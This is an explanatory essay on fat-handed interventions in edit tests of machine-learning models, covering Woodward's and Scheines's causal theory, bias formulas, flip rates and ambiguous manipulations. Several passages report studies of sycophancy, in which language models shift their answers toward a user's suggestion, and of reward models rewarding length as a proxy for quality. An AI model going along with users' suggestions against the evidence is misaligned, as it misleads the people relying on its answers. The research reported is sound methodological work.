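# Fat-handed interventions on model inputs, where one edit changes several features

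## What is a fat-handed intervention, and how can an edit to an input be one?

A fat-handed intervention is an intervention that affects an outcome by some route other than through its target, the thing the experimenter set out to change. The term comes from the philosophy of causation, and it applies to a common way of studying machine-learning models, in which a researcher changes one feature of an input to see whether the output changes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that scores customer-service replies gives higher scores to polite ones, and has a language model rewrite some replies to be more polite. The scores go up, but the rewrites are also 25 words longer than the originals. A scoring model that ignored politeness and gave higher scores to longer replies could have produced the same result.

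The researcher has run an edit test, which means comparing a model's output on an original input with its output on an edited version to learn whether the edited feature affects the output. Politeness is the target feature, and the extra 25 words are an off-target change. The naive estimate of politeness's effect is the full rise in score.

People run edit tests because a model's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model responds to. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a classifier that diagnoses patients from their records at several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their doctors write, so writing style predicts the diagnosis in the training records. A classifier that relies on style can do well on those hospitals and badly at a new one. Rewriting a record in another hospital's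 style, with the clinical facts unchanged, would reveal this reliance. Edits can also test what goal a system pursues. If an agent in a video game has always found a coin at the far right of the level, its behaviour doesn't show whether it is pursuing the coin or just heading to the far right, and moving the coin is the obvious way to find out.

Feder and colleagues sort such tests by how a good model should respond. An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the hospital's style, and the output should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should alter the correct answer, and the output should change. A minimal pair, a term from linguistics, is two inputs that differ in a single respect, like "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A contrast set is a small group of variants that people make by hand from one test example, usually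 changing each just enough to alter the correct answer. A cue-conflict stimulus combines conflicting versions of two features that normally agree, such as a cat's outline and an elephant's skin texture in one picture, so that the model's label indicates which feature decided it.

An edit test has a large advantage over a drug trial because researchers can run a model on both versions of a text, whereas they can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The hard part is producing the second version. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping "everything else" constant, which even a fluent writer would struggle to do.

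Researchers often have a language model make the edit, with instructions to leave everything else alone. *VoirDire* (2026), which runs edit tests on AI judges (models that grade text), specifies for each kind of edit what to change, how to change it, and what must be preserved for the pair to count. Its instruction for shortening Yelp reviews tells the rewriter to remove only redundancy and filler and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. Rewriters do not reliably follow instructions like this. *RATE* (2024), which uses language-model rewrites to test reward models (models that score another model's answers), acknowledges that the rewriters do not always leave off-target attributes unchanged. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) considers the same problem for prompts that strengthen or weaken a quality such as anger, and reports that manual inspection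 of its data showed no significant bias. Such inspection would probably catch a changed fact, but a reader going through pairs one at a time could easily miss a small, steady drift in length or vocabulary.

### Woodward's four conditions

Philosophers had worked out what a clean change would be before anyone ran these tests on language models. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defends the view that X causes Y when a suitable intervention on X would change Y, and the word "suitable" then needs a careful definition. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote the one Woodward gave. It sets four conditions on an intervention variable I, for a target X and an outcome Y. In plain words:

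1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch for the other causes of X, so that when I is on, they no longer influence X.
3. Every causal route from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route that does not go through X.

For the customer-service model, I is whether the researcher rewrites a reply, X is the reply's politeness and Y is the reply's score. Condition 1 holds if the rewriter did what the prompt asked. Condition 2 roughly holds if the rewriter makes every reply about equally polite, however curt the original was. Condition 3 fails if the score depends at all on length, because the rewrite then changes the score through the 25 extra words as well as through politeness.

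Read literally, condition 4 also fails, because length affects the score and the rewritten replies are now longer. But Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, interprets it as a ban on common causes of the intervention and the outcome. The researcher could satisfy that version by tossing a coin to decide which replies to rewrite, which would leave only the breach of condition 3.

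*Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, by Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, defines a fat-handed intervention as one that causes the outcome Y along two or more different paths. A surgical intervention, its opposite, affects the outcome only through the target. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, gives the example of a drug trial. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, but the act of giving it has a placebo effect and they recover. The experimenter caused the patients to take the drug, and taking it went together with recovery, but the drug did not cause the recovery. In the polite rewrites, the 25 words could be affecting the outcome as the placebo effect does in the trial.

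Woodward defines an intervention on X *with respect to* Y, so the same set of rewritten replies could be a surgical test of a model whose scores do not depend on length and a fat-handed test of a model whose scores do. Machine-learning researchers often use "fat-handed" more loosely. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) applies it to any intervention with more than one target, and *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (2024) treats "off-target" and "fat-hand" as synonyms, with the example of gene-editing experiments that commonly alter genes other than the intended one. On the first of these definitions, the polite rewrite is fat-handed if it changes the length, even if length has no effect on the model's score. Woodward's 2008 wording, quoted in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion in the extended cognition debate* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022), requires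 that the extra variables also affect Y. This narrower sense is more useful for edit tests, because an off-target change with no effect on the score cannot mislead anyone about what does affect it.

To know whether the edit was surgical, the researcher has to know whether the model responds to length, but the test was meant to find out what the model responds to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the general form of this worry and argues that the circle is not vicious, because judging an intervention on X requires causal knowledge about the other routes to Y, but not necessarily about whether X causes Y. So the researcher could test the effect of length first, say by padding some replies with neutral words and scoring them again, without assuming anything about politeness. The argument seems right, but a passage of text has many features that would each need such a check,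 and padding is itself an edit that may be fat-handed.

### Scheines's two diagrams

In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (2005), the philosopher Richard Scheines drew fat-hand interventions as graphs, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. The graphs follow from an account of why experiments work. When X and Y are associated in data that nobody has interfered with, there are three possible explanations: X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. Suppose an experimenter instead sets X by tossing a coin, as in a trial that assigns depressed patients to St. John's wort or a placebo. If the coin alone determines who takes what, every other arrow into X is removed, which rules out the second and third explanations. If X and Y are still associated, X is a cause of Y.

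The argument depends on the intervention having no path of its own to Y. Scheines's two diagrams show it with one:

(a) X ← I → Y

(b) X ← I → Z → Y

In (a) the intervention causes the outcome directly. In (b) it acts on the outcome through a third variable, Z. Either way, X and Y will be associated even if X has no effect on Y. Scheines calls (a) "fatal to causal inference". In (b) the experimenter can get around the problem by checking whether X and Y are still associated among cases with the same value of Z.

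If Z is length, conditioning on it means comparing polite and curt replies that are equally long. For example, a 90-word rewrite of a 65-word original is compared with an unedited 90-word original. This is impossible if no polite reply matches a curt one in length, as would happen if every original had 60 words and every rewrite had 85. Feder and colleagues list this requirement as positivity, which means that a case must have some chance of being in either group at every value of the variable being matched on. Even when the lengths overlap, the matching pairs rewrites of short replies with originals that were already long. If short replies mostly answer simple complaints, the comparison will also reflect differences in how difficult the complaints were. Diagram (b) shows the intervention as the only cause of Z, but the length of a real reply has many other causes.

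Diagram (a) can describe an edit test even when the model takes in only text and so can respond to a rewrite only through some feature of the text, which could serve as Z. This is because Scheines defines a direct cause relative to the variables in the graph. Suppose the rewriter also swapped common words for rarer ones, and the score depends on word frequency, which nobody measured. Then the researcher has no Z to condition on, and the path appears as an arrow straight from the rewrite to the score. Whether an edit test is the fatal case or the manageable one therefore depends largely on which off-target changes somebody has measured.

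### Why randomising does not remove the problem

Ordinary confounding can produce the same pattern in the data, but it arises differently. Suppose the researcher had edited nothing and had instead compared polite and curt replies in the company's archive. The polite ones might be longer there too, perhaps because experienced staff write replies that are both politer and more thorough. Experience would then be a confounder, a common cause of politeness and length. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, gives the example of wine and heart disease, where socio-economic status may influence both. An experimenter who randomly assigns people to drink wine or not breaks the influence of status on drinking, even without knowing that status was a cause of it. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, count it among the main advantages of such an experiment that an unmeasured common cause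 can no longer explain an association between the manipulated variable and anything else.

Randomly choosing which replies to rewrite does not separate politeness from length. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 replies, averaging 80 words, is rewritten to be more polite. Before the rewriting, the two groups differ only by chance in length, in the experience of the staff who wrote them, and in features nobody has thought of. Afterwards, the rewritten group averages 105 words and the other still averages 80. The coin toss removed whatever correlation the archive contained, but the edit created a new one between politeness and length. A larger sample only estimates the 25-word gap more precisely. Scoring every reply in both versions does not help either, because that removes the differences between replies, and the gap is between two versions of the same reply. Eberhardt and Scheines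 set such cases aside in a footnote to their theorems, noting that fat-hand interventions may amount to correlated interventions on two variables, and that the theorems then do not hold in general.

Scheines uses a separate term, treatment bias, for cases where something else causes the intervention. A researcher who rewrote mainly the replies to simple complaints would have this problem, and could avoid it by choosing replies with a coin toss.

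Experimenters in medicine can often take condition 3 for granted, and a distinction that Dong reports from the statistician Paul Holland helps explain why. A treatment, such as a drug or a diet, is something an experimenter can define and apply independently of the subject. An attribute belongs to the subject, and nobody can change it without changing the subject's other characteristics too. Dong notes that in a well-run trial, the assignment of a treatment has no second path to the outcome worth mentioning. In the text example, the rewrite is a treatment and politeness is an attribute. Rewriting replies on the toss of a coin is therefore a good experiment on the effect of *rewriting with this prompt*. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* describes its aim similarly, as estimating the effect of a given intervention. If the company wants to know whether running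 its replies through the prompt would raise their scores, the experiment answers the question, because the result should include the effect of the 25 words. It would be an error to report that result as the effect of politeness.

Holland concluded that attributes cannot be causes. Dong finds this too restrictive, because attributes such as mass and chemical composition have well-defined effects, and scientists have good ways of finding those effects even when the available interventions are not ideal. Whether politeness can be studied in the same way depends on whether anyone can change it without changing anything else about the text. If no one can, it depends on how much the off-target changes bias the naive estimate.

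## How do unintended changes bias the verdict on which feature matters?

The bias is easiest to work out for an additive model, whose score is a sum of separate contributions from the text's features. Few real models are this simple, but this case gives an exact formula.

Write the score of a customer-service reply as

score = c + tT + b₁Z₁ + b₂Z₂ + … + bₖZₖ

T is the target feature, which equals 1 if the reply is polite and 0 if it is curt. Politeness adds t points to the score. Z₁ to Zₖ are the other features that affect the score, such as the length in words or the number of typos. Each b is the number of points that one unit of the corresponding Z adds, for example points per word. c is the same for every reply.

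Subtracting the score of a curt reply from the score of its polite rewrite removes c and every feature that the rewrite left alone. What remains is t plus, for each feature that the rewrite altered, b times the size of the change. Averaging over all the pairs gives the naive estimate:

naive estimate = t + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₖdₖ

The terms after t are bias, where d₁ is the average change the edit made to Z₁, d₂ is the average change to Z₂, and so on.

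A better prompt can shrink the d's, but the b's depend on the model under test, so using the same rewrites on two reward models can distort the comparison between them. Suppose politeness adds 0.1 points in both models, but only the first also adds 0.02 points per word. If the rewrites are 25 words longer, the naive estimates are 0.6 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, and politeness appears to have six times as large an effect in the first. Small biases also add up, so ten off-target changes that each add 0.05 points produce as much bias as the 25 extra words.

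Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) applies the idea to text and separates two quantities. The *isolated* effect of a feature is its effect with the rest of the text held to the same distribution, which corresponds to t. The *natural* effect also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the feature in ordinary writing. An edit test may measure neither, because a rewriter can change other features along with politeness, and those changes may differ from the features that accompany politeness when people write.

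To check their method, Lin and colleagues constructed an outcome with known causes. They computed "helpful" votes for Amazon reviews as a weighted sum of ten word categories, plus noise, and then estimated the effect of one category at a time while adjusting for two to nine of the others. The estimates moved towards the true values as they adjusted for more categories. The formula predicts this, since adjusting for a category removes its term from the bias.

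A weaker result holds for models that are not additive. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, prove that the error is at most 2Lδ, where L is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of off-target change, and δ bounds the off-target difference that remains between the two groups of texts after any adjustment. For the polite rewrites, L is 0.02 and δ is 25, so the bound is 1.0, twice the actual bias of 0.5. They show that the plain difference in averages is correct if the other features have the same distribution in both groups, but say this may be unrealistic, because a method that systematically shifts one feature of a text is likely to shift related ones.

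### False credit, masking and reversal

The same 25 extra words can produce three different mistakes, depending on how the model responds to politeness and length.

| | Effect of politeness | Effect of each word | Effect of 25 words | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False credit | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Masking | 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reversal | 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

In the first row, politeness raises the score, but five-sixths of the rise comes from length. This is a realistic worry for reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the answers people prefer in training data, so a reward model can learn to use length as a stand-in for quality.

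Even a small off-target change can matter. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes a politeness test in which a language model rewrote users' prompts from polite to non-polite or the reverse, aiming to keep all other linguistic properties the same. One polite prompt begins "Can you please find me", and its non-polite version begins "Find me". If each extra word added 0.02 points, the three extra words in the polite version would add 0.06 points and turn a politeness effect of 0.1 into an estimate of 0.16.

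*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to go along with what a user suggests. The researchers inserted a sentence at the top of multiple-choice questions, such as one reporting that a professor who specialises in the topic said the answer is B. This moved the models towards B. But the sentence both reports an endorsement and mentions the letter B, so the researchers also ran a control sentence, "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing. The control produced between half and all of the shift that the professor's statement did. Someone who ran only the professor's sentence would have credited the whole shift to the professor's authority.

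In the masking row, the model adds half a point for politeness, but the researcher measures no effect. A naive estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no effect, unless the off-target changes are small or are known not to affect the score. In the reversal row, the company would conclude that politeness lowers scores. If it told its staff to be curt but keep their replies the same length, each reply would score half a point lower.

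Both rows assume a model that penalizes length, which could result from overcorrecting a preference for long replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) mentions such overcorrection in reward models trained to remove length bias. Masking doesn't require a length penalty, however. It occurs when the off-target contribution, b times d, has the opposite sign to the target's effect. If a model gives 0.02 points per word, and the edit for some other feature cuts 25 words, the off-target contribution is again −0.5.

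### Systematic and random off-target changes

Researchers usually report an estimate with a 95% confidence interval. The interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of pairs, so adding pairs narrows it around the biased estimate. If the score differences in the false-credit case have a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8 with 100 pairs and from about 0.58 to 0.62 with 10,000. Both intervals exclude the true effect of politeness, 0.1, though an interval from only 10 pairs would have been wide enough to include it.

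*RATE* includes a test where the right answer was known in advance. It added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite every review to switch whether it began with a vowel. The first letter should have almost no effect on a reward model's score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked, and the reward model gave lower scores to reviews with typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the rewrite removed both its opening vowel and its typos. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore gave "starts with a vowel" a negative effect, which grew with the number of typos added.

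An off-target change is systematic if it tends to go the same way from pair to pair, as the typo corrections did. Suppose instead that the rewriter adds 25 words to a random half of the replies and cuts 25 from the other half. The average change in length is zero, so the length term in the formula is zero too. Each pair is still off by half a point either way, but these errors cancel in the average, and here more pairs do help.

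Even if the average change in length is zero, the estimate can be biased when an extra word affects the score more in some replies than in others. Suppose each extra word adds 0.02 points to a reply to a complicated complaint and nothing to a reply to a simple one, and the two kinds of complaint are equally common. If the rewriter adds 25 words to every reply to a complicated complaint and cuts 25 from every reply to a simple one, the average change in length is zero. But replies to complicated complaints gain 0.5 points each and replies to simple ones lose nothing, so the estimate is 0.25 points too high. The bias arises because both the effect of length and the change in length depend on the type of complaint. If the rewriter had lengthened and shortened replies at random within each type, the errors would have cancelled.

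A nonlinear effect of length can bias the estimate in the same way, even without a second feature. Suppose every original has 80 words, and the model adds 0.02 points per word up to 80 and nothing beyond that. Replies that become 25 words shorter then score half a point less, while the score doesn't change for replies that become 25 words longer, so the estimate is 0.25 points too low.

An average off-target change of zero is reassuring only to the extent that the model is close to additive. *RATE*, which uses a second rewrite to correct for off-target changes, explicitly assumes a form of additivity. The reward is assumed to be the sum of two parts, one depending on the target and the features that rewriting never touches, and the other on the features that rewriting may alter. A researcher can partly check this by grouping the originals by length, topic or difficulty and seeing whether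 the off-target changes average zero within each group as well as overall.

### When the output is a label

Many models return a label, such as "toxic" or "acceptable", and researchers often report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the edit changed the label. A model usually chooses the label by comparing a score with a threshold, so a flip depends on how far the edit moved the score and how far the score was from the threshold before the edit.

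Suppose the company approves any reply that scores at least 7. With the false-credit numbers, the rewrite adds 0.6 points, 0.1 of them from politeness. If every original scores 6, the rewrites score 6.6 and no decision flips, even though every score rose. If every original scores 6.5, the rewrites score 7.1 and the flip rate is 100%. Politeness alone would have raised those scores only to 6.6 and flipped no decisions.

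*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) criticizes an earlier test of models' explanations because it inserted a word into the input and treated the word as relevant only if the predicted label changed. By that rule, a word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% is relevant, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% is not.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) derives a simple approximation of the flip rate for cases where scores are spread smoothly around the threshold and the shift is small. It applies to models slightly altered to save memory, where scores shift up and down about equally. The flip rate is roughly the density of cases at the boundary times the average size of the shift, divided by two because only a shift towards the boundary can cause a flip. An edit that raises every score does not need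 the division. If 20% of replies fall in each one-point band of score near the threshold, a rise of 0.6 flips about 12% of them, and politeness alone would flip about 2%. Under these conditions, the flip rate is biased in the same proportion as the score.

The approximation also shows that random off-target changes that cancel in the average score do not cancel in the flip rate. Suppose politeness has no effect, and the rewriter adds or cuts 25 words at random, moving each score up or down by 0.5. With the same spread of scores, about 5% of replies rise past the threshold and 5% fall below it. The average score stays the same, but about a tenth of the labels change, and the researcher might report that politeness changes the label in one case in ten.

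Tracking the direction of label changes helps with this. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), which pairs harmful inputs with minimally edited harmless ones, reports both the flip rate (how often the label changes) and how often the model labels both members of a pair correctly. It warns that a surface trigger can inflate the flip rate. In the politeness example, subtracting the downward flips from the upward ones would give the correct answer of zero. Neither scoring pairs nor subtracting flips would remove the effect of an off-target change that systematically pushes labels in the expected direction.

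A feature can seem almost irrelevant when judged by its effect on the average score, but important when judged by how many labels change. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) replaced a pronoun in online comments with the names of controversial public figures and ran the results through a toxicity model that gives scores from 0 to 1. On Reddit comments, some names raised the average score by a little over 0.03, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Yet they estimate that, among comments the model labels toxic in at least one version, roughly 10 to 40% could change label, depending on the threshold. These results are compatible because rises in some comments can offset falls in others when scores are averaged, and because the percentage covers only some of the comments.

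Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because some models favour their own answers by larger margins. Yao and colleagues measured each model's lead, which is how far it favoured its own answer over the suggested one, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduced that lead. The answer can flip to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Training after the initial stage multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20, and the later versions flipped less often than the originals even though the push was no smaller. Someone who compared only flip rates for suggestions placed before the question would have concluded that the training made the models resist suggestion.

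In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) make the same separation across 56 models and find that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, works mainly by widening the margin. A more confident model can shift further under the same pressure just because all its margins are larger, so they also divide each shift by the spread of that model's own margins.

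The choice of test cases affects flip rates too. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edits factors such as cost and severity in at most 45 cases per edit, and states that it selected the cases for diagnostic sensitivity instead of sampling them. This is a sensible way to find out whether a factor *can* change a decision, but the flip rate among the selected cases could be much higher than the rate among ordinary ones.

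It is usually better to measure the change in the score behind the label, if the researcher has access to it. Siegel and colleagues use the total shift in the label probabilities, which for two labels is 0.02 for a move from 49% to 51% and 0.48 for a move from 1% to 49%. This measure is never negative. Random changes therefore accumulate in it, as they do in flip rates, instead of canceling out, so an edit test needs a signed difference. The scale also matters. Yao and colleagues and De Marez and colleagues both work in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 1% only to 2.7%. If features add up in log-odds, they do not add up in probabilities, and the bias formula is exact only on the scale where they add up.

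### Ranking two rival hypotheses

Researchers often use edit tests to choose between explanations such as "the model rewards politeness" and "the model rewards length". *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, tests behaviours that might explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. For each behaviour, a language model adds it to the losing answer or removes it from the winning one, and the reward model scores the result. The language model is instructed to preserve length, style and other unrelated features "as closely as possible". By the formula, if each word is worth 0.02 points and politeness is worth 0.1, five extra words produce a bias as large as the effect of politeness.

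A researcher cannot tell from a single politeness edit whether politeness or length matters. If the edit adds 25 words and the estimated effect is 0.6, politeness could account for all of it, length could account for all of it at 0.024 per word, or the two could share it in any proportion. The researcher needs at least a second edit, and under some conditions can solve for the separate effects from several edits.

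Suppose the researcher does run a second edit, which pads each reply with neutral words, and simply compares the two naive estimates. Let w be the effect of one word, a the number of words that the polite rewrite adds, and m the number that the padding adds. If the padding changes nothing but length, the estimates are

politeness edit: t + aw

length edit: mw

When both effects are positive, length contributes more than politeness if mw is greater than t, but the test ranks politeness first if t + aw is greater than mw. It therefore ranks the hypotheses wrongly exactly when mw lies between t and t + aw. In the false-credit case, with 25 words of padding, mw is 0.5, which lies between 0.1 and 0.6, so the test ranks politeness first although length contributes five times as much. With 40 words of padding, mw is 0.8 and the test correctly ranks length first.

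If the two edits add the same number of words, their length terms are equal, so politeness ranks first whenever t is above zero, however small it is. This is because the polite rewrite makes the same length change as the padding and also adds politeness. A researcher who matched the padding to the polite rewrites and then compared the totals would guarantee this ranking. The matched padding is still useful, because subtracting its estimate from the polite rewrite's estimate gives 0.1, the correct effect of politeness in an additive model.

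The same condition applies to any two features and any two edits, as long as their effects add. The test reverses the ranking exactly when the difference in bias between the two estimates has the opposite sign to the true difference in effect, subtracting in the same order, and is larger in magnitude. In the example, the true effect of politeness minus that of length is −0.4, and the difference in bias is 0.5. If the padding had also added 0.2 points through some other feature, the difference in bias would have been 0.3, and the estimates of 0.6 for politeness and 0.7 for length would have been in the right order, though both would have been wrong. Equal biases never change a ranking, but they can still lead a researcher to reject a true hypothesis by giving an estimate the wrong sign.

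A wrong ranking of features can look decisive when effects are measured by labels. Suppose that all the original replies score 6.45 and the company approves replies that score at least 7. If the polite rewrites score 7.05 and the padded replies score 6.95, the polite rewrites flip every label and the padding flips none.

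## What if two features cannot be changed separately?

The bias formula assumes that the target feature has a single effect, t, which a clean enough edit would measure. Some features have no single effect, because there are several ways to change them and the model responds differently to each. Others cannot change unless something else in the text changes too.

### The cholesterol example

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the numerical version, each kind is either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one is high.

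| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore gives a probability of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind is high. In the imagined population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, so the overall rate is about 0.48. The same instruction could cut a typical person's risk by more than three-quarters or raise it by about two-thirds. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it sets does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

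A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. Suppose all the patients start with low HDL and low LDL, and a coin toss decides who gets a drug that brings total cholesterol up to medium by raising HDL. Heart disease develops in 40% of the control group and 10% of the treated group, so the researchers report that medium cholesterol is protective. Another team, whose drug raises LDL, finds a rate of 80% in its treated group and reports the opposite. Both teams randomised properly and brought every treated patient to medium cholesterol, and neither team's data shows that the result depended on which kind of cholesterol the drug raised. A third drug that raised HDL in half the patients and LDL in the other half would give a rate of 45%, and that team might conclude that total cholesterol hardly matters.

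Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer what medium cholesterol does. A researcher could give the whole range of effects, weight them by how likely each combination is, or say "can't tell". Reporting only one effect without saying there are others is misleading, and they point out that a randomised trial does this. The weighted answer has a modern counterpart in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), which compares detailed simulations with simplified models of them. To set a variable in the simplified model, the paper samples one of the detailed states that match the chosen value. An average over such samples is well defined, but it depends on how often the sampling picks each state.

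Whether a manipulation is ambiguous also depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease at medium cholesterol is 0.3 whichever kind is high, so both drugs have the same effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, whose probability is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high, so the effect of medium cholesterol on that disease still depends on the drug.

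### "Make it more helpful"

A rewriter prompted to make a reply more helpful has a similar choice. Suppose a customer cannot reset a password, and the company's reply omits a step. One rewriter adds the missing step and another adds an offer of further assistance. People rate both rewrites one point more helpful than the original, but the scoring model gives the first 0.8 points more than the original and the second 0.2 points less. A researcher would conclude that the model favours helpfulness if they used only the first rewriter, but that it penalizes helpfulness if they used only the second. A rewriter that made each change half the time would give an estimate of 0.3 points. Updating the rewriter could change that estimate even if the scoring model stayed the same.

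This differs from the bias in the politeness test, where the estimate of 0.6 was wrong because politeness had a true effect of 0.1. The estimates of 0.8 and −0.2 are both correct for the changes that produced them, and helpfulness in general has no single true effect to compare them with. Dong makes the same distinction and warns that the two problems can look alike, since either can make two studies of the same feature disagree. For example, if the second rewriter had also introduced typos, those might explain the lower score, and helpfulness could still have one consistent effect.

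*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) suggests that ambiguity is common, because everyday causal claims often concern broad variables whose effects depend heavily on how someone changes them. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives the condition for avoiding this ambiguity, which is that detailed variables should be grouped into one broad variable only if they "work the same way" under the interventions allowed. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, applies a similar test to temperature. Many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and almost all of them give it the same pressure at a fixed volume, so temperature can count as a cause of pressure. Woodward allows the condition to hold only approximately, which leaves some ambiguity. For example, if the two helpful rewrites had raised the score by 0.5 and 0.6, few people would object to saying that the model favours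 helpfulness.

One could also define the feature so that the condition holds. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) puts two detailed states in the same class if they have the same effect on the outcome. In the password example, this would put the missing step and the offer of assistance in different classes. This removes the ambiguity, but the classes may not match any feature people have a word for, and a different scoring model would produce different classes. Someone who wants to know whether a model favours helpfulness probably needs to define helpfulness in advance and then try several ways of adding it.

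People may disagree about what a feature includes. Dong discusses the example of race. Researchers dispute whether race includes ancestry, upbringing, biology or some mixture, so an intervention on race could mean changing quite different things. Helpfulness is less contested, but a researcher who thinks an offer of assistance is merely friendly would discard the second rewriter's edit as a failure and report 0.8.

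### Supervenience and Woodward's exemption

Even a feature with one consistent effect may be impossible to change by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* defines one set of properties as supervening on another, called the supervenience base, if the first cannot differ unless the second does too. The sentiment of a film review supervenes on its text, since nobody can turn praise into criticism without changing a word or punctuation mark. But the text can change while the sentiment stays the same, for example when "movie" replaces "film".

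Baumgartner and Gebharter show that a surgical intervention, as Woodward originally defined it, is impossible when two features cannot be changed separately. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The folding consists of potassium ions escaping from the leaf's cells, pressure dropping and tissue collapsing.

1. Anything that makes the leaf fold must also change something in the cells, because the folding supervenes on what the cells do.
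2. The folding does not cause those changes, because it consists of them and happens at the same time.
3. The touch must therefore affect the cells by a path that does not go through the folding.

An edit that changes both features breaks the condition that every causal route from the intervention to the outcome goes through the target. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain how experimenters can change a whole and its parts together without either causing the other.

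Any edit to a review's sentiment also changes its words, and a model can respond to the words. Read strictly, Woodward's conditions for an intervention would make every sentiment edit fat-handed for any model whose output depends on the words. But in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) rejects the requirement that an intervention leave the base (here, the words) unchanged, because that requirement would imply that features like sentiment never cause anything. Woodward also denies that the base is a confounder, since changing it is part of changing the feature.

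Woodward's revised definition of an intervention, from *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (circulated in 2011, published in a journal in 2015), makes an exception for features related by supervenience. As Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct it, every path from the intervention to the outcome must go through the target or through something related to the target by supervenience. The condition on other causes of the outcome has the same exemption. Baumgartner and colleagues call interventions that need this exemption "permissibly fat-handed". In a test of a review's sentiment, changing "delightful" to "tedious" would be permissible, but correcting typos at the same time would not be, unless sentiment supervenes partly on spelling.

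The exemption removes one objection to the sentiment test, but the researcher still has to show that the model responds to sentiment. A model that deducts a point for the word "tedious" would pass a test that used only that word, so the condition from the gas example is needed here too. If "dull", "a chore to sit through" and a sarcastic compliment all lower the score by about as much as "tedious" does, the model probably responds to sentiment. If only "tedious" lowers it, the model responds to that word, and its response to sentiment is as ambiguous as the effect of medium cholesterol.

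### Who decides what belongs to the base?

To use the exemption, a researcher has to know what the target supervenes on. Baumgartner and colleagues object that this makes permissibly fat-handed interventions useless for finding out what a phenomenon consists of. An experimenter who changes a part and the whole together has to know that the part belongs to the supervenience base before calling the intervention permissible, but the experiment was supposed to establish whether it does. They acknowledge that Woodward had a different purpose, which was to test for causes when some variables supervene on others.

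The objection matters little for sentiment and wording, because the relation between them is clear enough, but it matters more for politeness and length. If a four-word reply is curt partly because it has four words, then length belongs to the base of politeness, and some of the 25 extra words do not count as off-target; otherwise, all 25 are off-target. The rewrites get the same scores on either view, so we cannot use the scores to decide between them. Baumgartner and Gebharter similarly find that, for mechanisms, correlations under fat-handed interventions are equally consistent with a model in which the parts constitute the whole and one in which the intervention simply affects both.

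One proposal is to look at which changes experimenters have failed to make. If every known way of changing the whole also changes at least one of a set of parts, the best explanation is that the whole consists of those parts. The evidence is only inductive, since somebody may yet find a way to change the whole without changing any of them. The test applies to the parts as a set, so a single part may stay fixed while the whole changes. For example, one can raise total cholesterol without changing HDL, although HDL is part of it. So a polite rewrite with the same number of words as the original would not prove that length has nothing to do with politeness.

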